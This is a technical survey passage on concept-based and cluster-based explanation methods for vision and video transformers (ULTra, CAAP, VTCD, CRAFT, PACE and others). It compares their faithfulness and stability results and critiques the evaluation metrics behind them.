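*ULTra* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) also clusters maps from a single image, but it makes one map for each token. It reduces the token's vector at some layer to one number, such as the sum of its entries, and computes how that number changes with the attention weights of the earlier layers. Multiplying the results through the layers gives a relevance map of how much each input patch contributed to that token. Hierarchical clustering then groups the maps, so tokens that draw on the same parts of the image end up together. The method adds the maps in each cluster and assigns each pixel to the cluster whose summed map has the highest value there.

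Unlike ViT-CX, ULTra divides the image into regions, and these regions fit real objects well. On COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn region labels, ULTra's regions had a mean overlap of 35.6% with the labels, using a DINO ViT-B/16 and no extra training. The best earlier unsupervised method in the comparison reached 30.2% and required training.

Good overlap with objects is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the procedure doesn't use a class score. Suppose someone attached two classifiers to the same vision transformer, one that relies on the duck and one that relies on the water. ULTra would produce the same regions for both, with the same segmentation score, although faithful explanations of the two would have to differ. The experiment with DINO had no class prediction to explain, because DINO learns without labels.

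Hosseini and colleagues also ran a perturbation test, but it measures how far a token's vector moves, not how the prediction changes. On ViT-B/32 with images from the labelled PASCAL VOC collection, masking the most relevant patches moved the vector by 15.5 on average, against 13.2 for the least relevant ones. With noise instead of masking, the distances were 10.2 and 7.0. The maps contain information about where a token's content comes from, but the difference with masking is modest, and its size again depends on what replaces the patches.

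### CAAP: inserting tokens instead of pixels

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, March 2026) presents CAAP, a more recent method that computes its scores without masking the image. CAAP works on the vectors inside the network. It runs the model once on the real image and once on a blank white one. For each patch, it takes the tokens of that patch and its immediate neighbours (a 3 by 3 block) from the real run, inserts them into the blank run over roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and records the class score. CAAP uses fixed blocks of patches rather than clusters, but it is a useful comparison for ViT-CX.

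Izadi and colleagues evaluated both methods on samples of 500 ImageNet validation images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the areas for four large models were:

| Model | Deletion, CAAP | Deletion, ViT-CX | Insertion, CAAP | Insertion, ViT-CX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 0.427 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.714 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.344 | 0.503 | 0.759 | 0.697 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 0.431 | 0.495 | 0.801 | 0.780 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 0.316 | 0.386 | 0.648 | 0.590 |

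CAAP beats ViT-CX throughout, most clearly on CLIP-L/14, a model trained to match images with text. On DeiT3-L/16, however, the gradient-based Libra IxG+ did better than CAAP, with an insertion area of 0.695 and a larger gap between insertion and deletion. Such areas are comparable only within one paper. On a ViT-B/16, ViT-CX has a deletion area of 0.161 in Xie and colleagues' experiments and 0.339 in Izadi and colleagues'. The two sets of experiments may differ in model weights, sample and replacement value.

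Izadi and colleagues also pasted the same 3 by 3 blocks as pixels into a blank image, which tests whether working inside the network makes a difference. On ViT-L/16, this gave a deletion area of 0.556 and an insertion area of 0.695, clearly worse than CAAP's. On DeiT3-L/16, the results were nearly the same as CAAP's (0.333 and 0.645). CAAP's scores changed little when the blank image was black, grey or noisy instead of white, which is reassuring given how much the replacement matters elsewhere. The deletion and insertion tests still alter pixels, replacing them with a constant value or a blur.

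Also, no photograph produces a few real tokens among blank ones. Tokens have exchanged information by the later patched layers, so a token's high score applies only roughly to the region it came from. Like ViT-CX, CAAP credits each of several sufficient regions because it measures what a region can do by itself. It can therefore miss evidence that works only in combination, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully model interactions between patches. If a network needed both an eye and a beak in distant patches to recognise a duck, inserting either one alone could leave the score near zero.

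## Video Transformer Concept Discovery: clusters shared across inputs and scored by random removal

ViT-CX and ULTra cluster one image at a time. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) clustered many inputs to a video transformer together. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), builds on ACE and CRAFT, two earlier methods for convolutional networks.

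### ACE and CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE. It takes 50 training images of one class and cuts each into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, so the pieces range from bits of texture to whole objects. It resizes every segment, runs it through the network (Inception-V3 in the experiments) and groups the activations of a late layer by k-means with 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 segments nearest each centroid and discards clusters that come from only a few images. A cluster's score, called TCAV, is the fraction of the class's images whose class score would rise, by any amount, if their activations moved slightly towards the cluster.

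For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. They also found that ACE can return near-duplicate clusters. In one class, it produced separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. Such duplicates can substitute for each other, and removing one cluster at a time does not reveal this.

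Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced the segments with random crops, since the grey filling around ACE's segments may bias the result. They also replaced k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation, so that one crop can contain several concepts. To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies each one's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. The score is the total Sobol index,

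$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid m_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $m_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all concepts except $i$. It is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept's strength were fixed. A concept that matters only in combination with others still gets credit. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in this order lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order.

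### From video features to shared clusters

A video transformer works like an image transformer, except that each token stands for a small block of space and time. VTCD randomly samples 30 videos, takes the key vectors from every attention head in every layer, and groups them in two stages.

In the first stage, VTCD divides each video's tokens into about 12 connected regions called tubelets, using SLIC, a variant of k-means that also takes position into account. A tubelet might follow a hand through part of the clip. VTCD then represents each tubelet by the average of its key vectors.

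The second stage clusters the tubelets of all the videos together. Because the vectors contain negative values, Kowal and colleagues used convex non-negative matrix factorisation. Let $T$ be a matrix with one tubelet vector per row. The method looks for

$$T \approx ZD, \qquad D = GT, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; G \ge 0,$$

where each row of $G$ sums to one. Every row of the concept dictionary $D$ is then a weighted average of real tubelets, whatever their signs. The result is a set of clusters for each head, with a mask for each cluster that marks its tokens in every video. The same cluster can mark a falling cup in one clip and a falling pen in another.

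### Importance by random removal

Kowal and colleagues found that zeroing one cluster's tokens at a time had little effect, because transformers tolerate small disturbances in their attention layers. They instead remove many clusters at once, chosen at random from all layers and heads, and average over thousands of such removals. They call the procedure Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS). If $C^k$ is the $k$-th random set of removed clusters, the score of cluster $c_i$ is

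$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbb{D}(\tilde y, y) - \mathbb{D}(\hat y_k, y)\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[c_i \in C^k].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\tilde y$ is the model's normal prediction, and $\hat y_k$ is its prediction with the set removed. $\mathbb{D}$ measures performance, for example accuracy, and the last factor is 1 if the set contains $c_i$ and 0 if not. A cluster scores highly if performance tends to fall when the removed set includes it.

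Suppose a network has three clusters, A, B and C, and its prediction is correct as long as A or B remains. C has no effect. CRIS removes each of the eight possible sets of clusters once, including the empty set. Performance falls from 1 to 0 only when {A, B} or {A, B, C} is removed.

| Cluster | Drop when removed alone | Failing sets that contain it | CRIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
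| B | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

Removing A, B and C one at a time gives each a score of zero, as it did for the substitute beak tokens. Removing random sets gives A and B higher scores than C, because some sets contain both A and B. C still scores above zero because it was also removed in one of the failures caused by removing A and B. CRIS scores therefore only make sense relative to each other.

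The share of clusters removed affects which joint effects the scores can detect. If $r$ clusters are substitutes and the procedure removes each with probability $q$, removing one matters only when the other $r-1$ are also gone, which has probability $q^{\,r-1}$. With four substitutes, that is 12.5% of the time at $q = 0.5$ and 51% at $q = 0.8$. This is a good reason to remove a high percentage, as Kowal and colleagues do. But a high percentage also makes it harder to detect clusters that are necessary together. If all four are necessary, removing one makes a difference only when the other three are present, which happens 0.8% of the time at $q = 0.8$.

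The formula also divides by the number of sets $K$, whereas RISE, the image method that inspired CRIS, corrects for how often its masks keep each pixel. A cluster that happens to fall into more sets therefore scores slightly higher. With the 4,000 sets that Kowal and colleagues used for most models and a removal probability of one half, the number of sets containing a cluster typically varies by about 1.6%, which could reorder clusters with nearly equal scores. Dividing by the number of sets that contain the cluster would avoid this.

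*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) directly compares removing random sets of a network's parts with removing one part at a time. Its method, COAR, removes random sets and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which parts are missing. On ResNet-50, where the parts were 22,720 convolutional filters, COAR's predictions for new random sets of 5% of the filters had a correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs. Adding up the effects of single removals gave a correlation of 0.34. COAR also did better than single removals on ViT-B/16, where the parts were 82,944 rows of weight matrices. The test sets resemble the sets COAR learns from, which favours it, but on a smaller network its correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test sets contained 50% more parts.

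Removing concepts one at a time is sometimes adequate. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues proved that it gives the best possible deletion and insertion results in the layer just before a linear classifier. The class score there is a sum of the concepts' contributions, so the effect of removing one concept doesn't depend on which others are present. This argument doesn't apply to VTCD, which removes clusters throughout the network.

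### Tests on a tracking model and an action classifier

Kowal and colleagues ran the main tests on two models. TCOW tracks an object even while it is hidden, and they tested it on Kubric, a set of 4,000 synthetic videos. VideoMAE classifies actions, and they tested it on Something-Something-v2, which contains 220,847 real clips of people doing things such as "dropping something into something". They measured performance by the overlap between predicted and true object masks for TCOW, and by accuracy on a target class for VideoMAE.

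The first baseline used random crops instead of tubelets, as in CRAFT, and scored them by removing them one at a time. The second kept the crops but scored them with CRIS. The table gives the area under the performance curve as clusters are removed in order of importance.

| Method | TCOW, most important first (low is better) | TCOW, least important first (high is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
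|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, single removals | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| VTCD (tubelets, CRIS) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

VTCD is best in every column. On TCOW, most of the gain comes from the tubelets, and the new scoring changes little. The scoring contributes more on VideoMAE, where it doubles the area under the curve when the least important clusters are removed first.

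With the clusters held fixed, CRIS clearly beat single removals and a random order on both models. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, did about as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. The comparison somewhat favours CRIS because CRIS scores clusters by zeroing them, and the test also zeroes clusters.

Removing up to 70% of the least important clusters raised VideoMAE's accuracy. Kowal and colleagues also ranked whole attention heads for six classes that involve spilling or pouring. Removing the lowest-ranked third raised accuracy on these classes from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. They attribute the gains to the removed parts being irrelevant to the target classes, but those parts may instead have supported competing answers. Accuracy on spilling videos rises if the model becomes more likely to answer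 "spilling" in general, and performance on the other classes would show whether that happened.

The clusters' content is at least plausible. For "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's highest-scoring cluster covers the object until it falls, then both the object and the container. Its second-highest-scoring cluster covers only the container. In TCOW, the top cluster follows the target and similar-looking objects nearby, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as the model first identifying possible distractors. The removal tests don't show whether the model uses the cluster this way.

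### Concepts shared between models

To look for common concepts, Kowal and colleagues added two more models: a version of VideoMAE trained without labels, and InternVideo, which learned from videos and images paired with text. They ran VTCD on all four with the same videos and compared where the clusters lie. For one cluster from each model, with masks $B^1$ to $B^4$, the overlap is

$$R = \frac{\lvert B^1 \cap B^2 \cap B^3 \cap B^4 \rvert}{\lvert B^1 \cup B^2 \cup B^3 \cup B^4 \rvert}.$$

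They considered only the most important 15% of each model's clusters and kept combinations with an overlap above 15%. This left 40 combinations of four clusters, which they call Rosetta concepts, with a mean overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% across all possible combinations.

The selection rule guarantees a mean above 15%, so the contrast between 17.1% and 0.6% is less informative than it looks. A better test would count how many combinations pass the threshold when the masks are shuffled between videos. However, overlap among four masks is a strict measure, because any two of the clusters overlap at least as much as all four do, and usually more.

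Many of the shared clusters in early layers mark fixed regions of the frame, whatever the video contains. Models that divide a video into similar grids could agree on these without learning anything similar about objects. Agreement in later layers is more interesting, because all four models have clusters that follow individual objects, and three have clusters that mark a container before anything drops into it. The version of VideoMAE trained without labels also has clusters for such events, although nobody trained it on containers.

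Agreement between models is different from run stability, which here would mean that VTCD finds and ranks the same clusters in one network when it starts from 30 other videos or another random seed. Either can hold without the other. With thousands of clusters to choose from, a search can find good matches between two models even if half of each model's list would change in a rerun. A method can also return the same clusters for a model on every run, even if different models' clusters have nothing in common.

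Later work on images shows how easily shared concepts can be mistaken for concepts that affect predictions. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision transformers together: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. The code computed from any one model has to reconstruct the activations of all three, so training favours shared concepts. Concepts that were active in all three models for the same patches tended to contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. The paper concludes that the most important concepts are highly universal, but "important" here means important for reconstructing activations. Thasarathan and colleagues didn't measure how removing a concept changes a prediction.

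They also compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model alone. The share of concepts with a close match was 38% for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They take the low figures as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds also differ, so the figures mean little without a measurement of that difference.

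### Number of clusters, layer and replacement

VTCD chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares how close each vector is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one. This score doesn't take the prediction into account, although the number of clusters affects the importance scores. Suppose one cluster is necessary for a correct answer, so removing it always lowers accuracy by 1. If a finer clustering splits it into two halves and either half is enough for a correct answer, removing one half lowers accuracy only when the other is also missing. If each cluster is removed with probability 0.5, the average drop falls to 0.5, and with four such pieces it falls to 0.125. A concept could therefore rank lower only because the algorithm divided it more finely. The SLIC stage adds another setting, compactness, which Kowal and colleagues tuned by hand for each model. They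 acknowledge that it makes scattered concepts hard to capture.

VTCD covers all layers, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one in advance. The most important clusters, on average, were in the sixth and twelfth layers of VideoMAE but in the third layer of TCOW, a tracking model whose last layer had the least important ones. An analyst who followed the usual advice to study the last layer would have missed most of what TCOW depends on.

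However, removals in different layers interfere with each other. VTCD computes the masks from a run with nothing removed. After it zeroes a cluster in layer 3, for example, the tokens in layer 9 have different contents, and the layer-9 mask may no longer cover what it did before. Some of the loss that CRIS measures for a late cluster may therefore come from removing the wrong tokens.

Like blacked-out pixels, the zeros that replace a removed cluster can push the activations away from their usual values, as Shah and colleagues note for zeroed parts of a network. If the zeros replace the keys themselves, the removed token's value still reaches the other tokens, and the token may get more attention than before. Its attention score with every query becomes 0, which the softmax turns into a weight of 1 before normalising, whereas a score of −2 would have given a weight of 0.14. Replacing clusters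 with average vectors, or dropping their tokens from the sequence, would show how much the ranking depends on using zeros.

### Latent components in CLIP

In *From What to How* (May 2025), Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues compared ways of scoring concepts inside the image-text model CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 dictionary entries on the CLS token after the last block, with at most 64 entries active per image. These entries, which they call latent components, are clusters only in a loose sense, and they group whole images, not patches. The output to explain was the cosine similarity $y$ between the image vector $x$ and the vector $t$ of a class name.

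One common score, Logit Lens, is the cosine similarity between an entry's direction $v_j$ and the text vector. It is the same for every image. The method that Dreyer and colleagues propose multiplies the entry's activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the output, which estimates the effect of setting the entry to zero. They show that, if one bias term in the network is small,

$$a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \approx a_j\,\kappa_j\bigl[\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\bigr],$$

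where $\kappa_j$ is a positive scaling factor. The first term in the bracket is Logit Lens. The second lowers the score of an entry that points the same way as the image vector, because strengthening a direction that already dominates the image hardly changes the angle to the text.

The tests covered 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. The local deletion test zeroes the top ten entries in each image's own ranking, one after another. The global test averages the scores over the images of a class and uses one ranking for all of them. The insertion test uses each image's own ranking.

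On CLIP ViT-L/14, activation times gradient did best overall, with the largest drops in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. Integrated Gradients was close behind in deletion, with areas under the curve between 16.8 and 17.8 in the two tests, compared with 20.0 for Logit Lens and more than 25 for a random order.

The results across four sizes of CLIP were more mixed. Logit Lens multiplied by activation was about as good as the gradient methods in deletion but often weaker in insertion, perhaps because it lacks the second term. Integrated Gradients did better when many entries were missing, but it took about ten times as much compute. Ranking entries by activation alone worked poorly, and in the two largest models some of the most active entries seemed to contribute nothing to the match or even weaken it.

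The order of the methods changed completely when the global scores came from 500 random images instead of images of the class. Plain Logit Lens then did best by a wide margin. It needs no reference images, so a poor choice of them cannot affect it. The quality of a global ranking therefore depends on the sample used to compute it, and this presumably applies to VTCD's 30 videos too.

Multiplying activation by gradient estimates the effect of single removals, the approach that failed in VTCD. It probably works here because only a normalisation, a linear map and a cosine follow the last block, which is close to the linear case where single removals are optimal. Dreyer and colleagues did not include random sets in their comparison, so it is unknown whether these would do better than activation times gradient.

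A medical example supports the scores without relying on zeroed activations. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier for melanoma on the image vectors of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and one of the most influential vector entries responded to a red tint in the background. When they added red to the photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier evidently associated redness with harmless lesions. The added red probably also changed another influential entry, which responded to pink, so the experiment is better evidence for the reliance on redness than for either entry's score.

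## PACE: a probabilistic model of token clusters

In *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) introduced PACE, which fits a statistical model to the patch tokens of many images. They measured how well a simple classifier could recover the vision transformer's prediction from the result, whereas VTCD scores its clusters by removing them. They also trained PACE to give similar explanations for an image and an altered copy of it, and measured how similar those explanations were.

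### Images as mixtures of concepts

PACE adapts topic models, which treat a document as a mixture of topics and each word as a draw from one of them. Here, the image is the document, its patch tokens are the words, and concepts are the topics. Each concept is a Gaussian distribution over token vectors, with a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes how far its tokens spread in each direction.

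The model is a story about how the data could have arisen:

1. The image draws a list of concept shares, $\theta$, from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one.
2. Each patch $j$ draws one concept at random, using $\theta$ as the probabilities.
3. The patch draws its token $e_j$ from that concept's Gaussian.
4. The image draws its predicted label from a linear classifier that sees only $\bar z$, the share of patches in each concept. The probability of class $n$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta_n^\top \bar z)$, where $\eta_n$ is a list of learned weights.
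5. The image and an altered copy draw a marker for "same image", which is more probable if their concept shares are alike.

The generative model assigns a probability to every observed quantity so that an algorithm can infer the concepts from the tokens. It doesn't describe how a vision transformer actually produces its tokens. The result has three levels: the Gaussians describe the dataset, $\theta$ describes one image, and each patch's concept probabilities describe that patch.

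PACE weights each patch by the CLS token's attention to it in the last layer, averaged over the heads. It treats a patch with weight $a_j$ as if it occurred $J a_j$ times, where $J$ is the number of tokens. The experiments use 197 tokens, so a patch with weight 0.2 counts about 39 times. The images have only 196 patches each, so PACE apparently treats the CLS token as another patch.

PACE partly answers Xie and colleagues' objection to attention-based explanations, because it clusters token contents and uses attention only as a weight. However, it clusters the final patch tokens, which can no longer affect a class prediction read from the CLS token.

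PACE's clusters are Gaussians that can have different shapes, and a token can belong partly to several of them. If the Gaussians were all round and equally narrow and each token belonged to exactly one, fitting them would amount to k-means.

### Three terms in the training objective

Computing the exact probabilities would take too long, so PACE uses variational inference. This replaces them with simpler distributions and adjusts those to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. Let $\phi_{jk}$ be the estimated probability that patch $j$ belongs to concept $k$, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average of these probabilities over the patches. The objective is a plain sum,

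$$L = L_e + L_f + L_s.$$

The first term, $L_e$, is high when tokens lie close to the centres of their concepts. It also keeps each image's concept shares near the Dirichlet prior, which favours a few large shares over many small ones.

The second term rewards concepts from which the linear classifier can predict the vision transformer's label $\hat y$:

$$L_f = \eta_{\hat y}^\top \bar\phi - \log \sum_n \exp(\eta_n^\top \bar\phi).$$

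The third term compares the image with its altered copy, whose average is $\bar\phi'$, and with other images $f$:

$$L_s = \beta^\top(\bar\phi \circ \bar\phi') - \log \sum_{f} \exp\bigl(\beta^\top(\bar\phi \circ \bar\phi_f)\bigr),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\beta$ contains learned weights. An image scores well if its concepts resemble those of its copy more than those of other images. During training, the other images come from the same batch.

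### How a patch gets its concepts

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a rule for updating each patch. In logarithms, it is

$$\log \phi_{jk} = c_j + \Psi(\gamma_k) - \frac{a_j}{2}\Bigl[(e_j-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(e_j-\mu_k) + \log\lvert\Sigma_k\rvert\Bigr] + \frac{1}{J}\bigl(\ell_k + s_k\bigr),$$

where $c_j$ makes the probabilities of the patch sum to one. The square bracket measures how badly the token fits concept $k$, given the concept's centre and spread. The number $\gamma_k$ is the concept's current weight in the whole image, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, which falls steeply as $\gamma_k$ approaches zero. A patch therefore tends to join concepts that are already common in its image.

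The last two quantities come from $L_f$ and $L_s$. The label's contribution is

$$\ell_k = \eta_{\hat y,k} - \sum_n p_n\, \eta_{n,k},$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that PACE's linear classifier currently gives class $n$. It raises the concepts typical of the predicted label and lowers those typical of competing classes. The other contribution, $s_k$, does the same for concepts that are strong in the altered copy and weak in other images.

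Wang and colleagues print this rule without the attention weight on $\log\lvert\Sigma_k\rvert$. The version above includes the weight, as their objective does. With 768 dimensions, the printed rule would penalize a concept by a factor of about 2,000 for being only 1% wider in every direction.

After updating the patches, PACE recomputes the image's weights as $\gamma_k = \alpha_k + \sum_j a_j \phi_{jk}$, where $\alpha_k$ comes from the prior. During training, it also sets each Gaussian's centre and covariance to the weighted mean and covariance of its tokens. For a new image, it keeps the Gaussians fixed and repeats the patch and weight updates until they converge. The concept vector $\theta$ is then roughly $\gamma$ rescaled to sum to one.

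### Scores on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested PACE with 100 concepts on ViT-Base, using four datasets. Color is a synthetic set of 2,000 images with coloured areas on a black background, where one class is red or yellow and the other is green or blue. The other three datasets contain photographs. Flower covers 102 kinds of flower, Cars covers 196 car models, and CUB covers 200 bird species.

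To measure faithfulness, they trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to predict the vision transformer's label from $\theta$, and recorded its accuracy on test images. To measure stability, they altered each test image with the kind of augmentation used in training, computed a new vector $\theta'$ and took the relative change,

$$\frac{\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert},$$

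so a lower value is better. Each cell below gives faithfulness first and this error second.

| Method | Color | Flower | Cars | CUB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.47 / 4.39 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 1.21 | 0.34 / 1.55 | 0.44 / 2.02 |
| LIME | 0.54 / 1.50 | 0.06 / 1.54 | 0.02 / 1.45 | 0.03 / 1.80 | 0.16 / 1.57 |
| Saliency | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
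| AGI | 1.00 / 1.40 | 0.54 / 1.21 | 0.34 / 1.83 | 0.49 / 2.53 | 0.59 / 1.74 |
| CRAFT | 0.59 / 4.49 | 0.01 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.76 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 1.85 |
| PACE | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.56 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.11 |

SHAP estimates Shapley values, saliency uses the gradient of the class score, and AGI adds up gradients along paths to adversarial images. These methods and LIME have no concepts, so Wang and colleagues used 768-entry vectors for them.

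PACE has a large lead in stability on every dataset, but its lead in faithfulness comes mostly from Flower. On Color and Cars it only ties with saliency, the simplest method in the table. Wang and colleagues call its 0.50 on Cars very high for a linear classifier with 196 classes, since random guessing would be right about once in 200 images. Still, a score of 0.50 means that the best available linear classifier, given all 100 concept shares of a car image, predicts the network's answer wrongly half the time.

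CRAFT's scores on the photographs are no better than chance, but they are probably weak evidence about CRAFT itself. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) left CRAFT out of its test on a vision transformer because CRAFT's factorisation needs activations without negative values. CRAFT also finds concepts for one class at a time. If the seventh entry of the vector stands for a petal in one class and a stem in another, it has no consistent meaning for a single regression to use. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with either problem. On a ResNet-50 with 101 kinds of object, Kumar and Ahuja found that CRAFT's concepts gave the network's top class for 90.6% of images, but their probabilities across all classes were almost as far off as those from random concepts.

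The concepts look sensible. On Color, the top four concepts match the four colours. For the black-footed albatross in CUB, the top three are ocean, brown feathers and long wings, and Wang and colleagues describe such features as crucial for the classification. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't remove any features to test whether the classification changed. Like the water in the six-token example, the ocean could be a good predictor that the model never used.

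### The predicted label at test time

Wang and colleagues define PACE's explainer as a function of the tokens, the attention weights and the vision transformer's predicted label, all of which they treat as known at test time. The faithfulness score is partly circular because the logistic regression predicts this label from a concept vector that was computed using it.

In their theoretical analysis, Wang and colleagues restrict the weights $\eta$ to between −1 and 1. Under the update rule, the label can then favour one concept over another by at most 4/197 in the log odds, or about 2% in the odds. For a token with average attention, this is equivalent to a difference of 8 between its squared distances to the two centres. A token's squared distance to the centre of its own concept is about 768 on average, so the label should rarely decide which concept a single token is assigned to. The label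 would matter even less if the software counts a patch $J a_j$ times, as the text describes, rather than $a_j$ times, as in the equations.

When two concepts fit about equally well, however, the preference for common concepts can magnify a small effect of the label. Suppose all of an image's tokens fit two concepts equally well, and the label favours the first by 2/197. The first update moves the shares from 50% each to about 50.25% and 49.75%. The gap grows with every round, and after about eight rounds the first concept's share is the whole image. With the opposite label, the second concept's would be. On a dataset of such images, logistic regression would recover every label, even though the tokens fit both concepts equally well.

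Real images are rarely so evenly balanced, and the scores of 0.50 on Cars and 0.56 on CUB show that the concept vector doesn't simply copy the label. How much the label adds to these scores is unknown, but Wang and colleagues could find out by explaining the test images again without the label's contribution, or with a wrong label. If the concept vector followed the wrong label, the part of the score that the label adds would be leakage.

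Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied the same problem for methods that score input features. They proved that a method with access to the true label can select a few features that make the label easier to predict than the whole input does. In their example, a hospital note reports that a patient "denies chest pain". An explanation of the patient's readmission risk could omit "denies", raising the apparent risk from 55% to 80%. Using the model's predicted label instead avoids leaking the true one on average, but the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Using the predicted label would not help PACE, because that label is the target in its test. Most competing methods also take the class to explain as an input, so their scores may include some leakage too.

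The safest remedy is to withhold the label from the explainer. SUWR, a method from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), reveals features one at a time without access to the label or to the features it hasn't yet chosen, so it cannot encode either. PACE could use labels to learn its concepts and then explain new images from tokens and attention alone.

Even then, the score would show only that the concept vector contains information about the label. On CUB, the logistic regression learns 100 weights for each of 200 classes, and it can use concepts that nobody would call an explanation. Kumar and Ahuja showed this problem with a more complex model from earlier work, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from the concepts. It matched the original network's top class in 9% of images when the concepts were perfect and in 97.6% when they were random.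 PACE's regression is far simpler, but it would still be useful to replace the 100 concepts with 100 random directions and measure how much accuracy remains.

Kumar and Ahuja recommend a second model that needs no training and uses the explanation's own scores. PACE already has such scores in $\eta$, which links each concept to each class. Predicting the label with $\eta$ would test these links, whereas fitting a new regression can replace them with better ones.

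### Perfect scores for empty explanations

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on a test of input stability. A constant explanation has an error of 0 on PACE's measure for any dataset and any augmentation, since $\theta - \theta' = 0$.

An explanation can also get a low error by being nearly constant. Suppose a background concept takes up 90% of every image. One photograph has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), and its altered copy has (0.9, 0, 0.1). Everything that distinguished the photograph from others has changed, yet the error is only 0.16. Without the background, the vectors would be (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with an error of 1.41. Logistic regression could use the small entries as well as large ones by giving them larger weights.

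PACE's errors of 0.05 on Cars and CUB would be easier to interpret if Wang and colleagues also reported the typical difference between the explanations of two unrelated images. Their training objective is better than their error measure in this respect, because it compares each image with other images as well as with its copy. If every image had the same explanation, $L_s$ would stay at the level of chance.

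The measure also penalises changes of scale. On Color, SHAP's error of 4.39 is possible only if the vectors of the altered images were, on average, more than three times as long as those of the originals, though the entries could have kept the same ranking. PACE's vectors always sum to one, which rules out most such changes. Wang and colleagues mention rescaling the other methods' vectors before measuring sparsity, but not before measuring stability.

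A constant explanation would score poorly on faithfulness, since no classifier can recover different labels from the same vector. But an explanation that merely restates the label can score well on both faithfulness and stability. For example, a vector with 100 entries can encode each of the 200 bird species by setting a different pair of entries to 0.5 and the rest to zero.

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Stability error | Share of entries near zero |
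|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, average of four datasets | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| The same single concept for every image | Chance | 0 | 0.99 |
| A code for the predicted label | 1.00 | 0 if the prediction stays the same | 0.98 |

The third explanation, which contains no information about the image beyond the model's prediction, scores better than PACE on faithfulness and sparsity. It also scores better on stability when the augmentation doesn't change the prediction.

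Removal tests are harder to satisfy with a code for the label, because they need units whose removal has a predictable effect, and such a code would have no part of the image to remove. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) combines a removal test with a stability test for vision transformers explained through the parts of an object. On 200 images, the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it from the image was 0.94, against at most 0.34 for competing methods. Its parts also scored 93.4 for stability, compared with 79.3 for the strongest competitor.

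### Training for the properties that the tests measure

PACE's objective rewards faithfulness and stability, the two properties on which Wang and colleagues compare it with other methods. They regard this as a strength because, if a trustworthy explanation needs both, a method should aim for them directly. They also argue that earlier methods met only some of the requirements they set.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, make a more general case for this approach. Methods such as LIME and SmoothGrad implicitly favour one property over others. Their method instead optimises a weighted sum of the properties, and the user sets the weights. They cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with robust ones. PACE adds its three terms without adjustable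 weights, so users can't control the trade-off between them.

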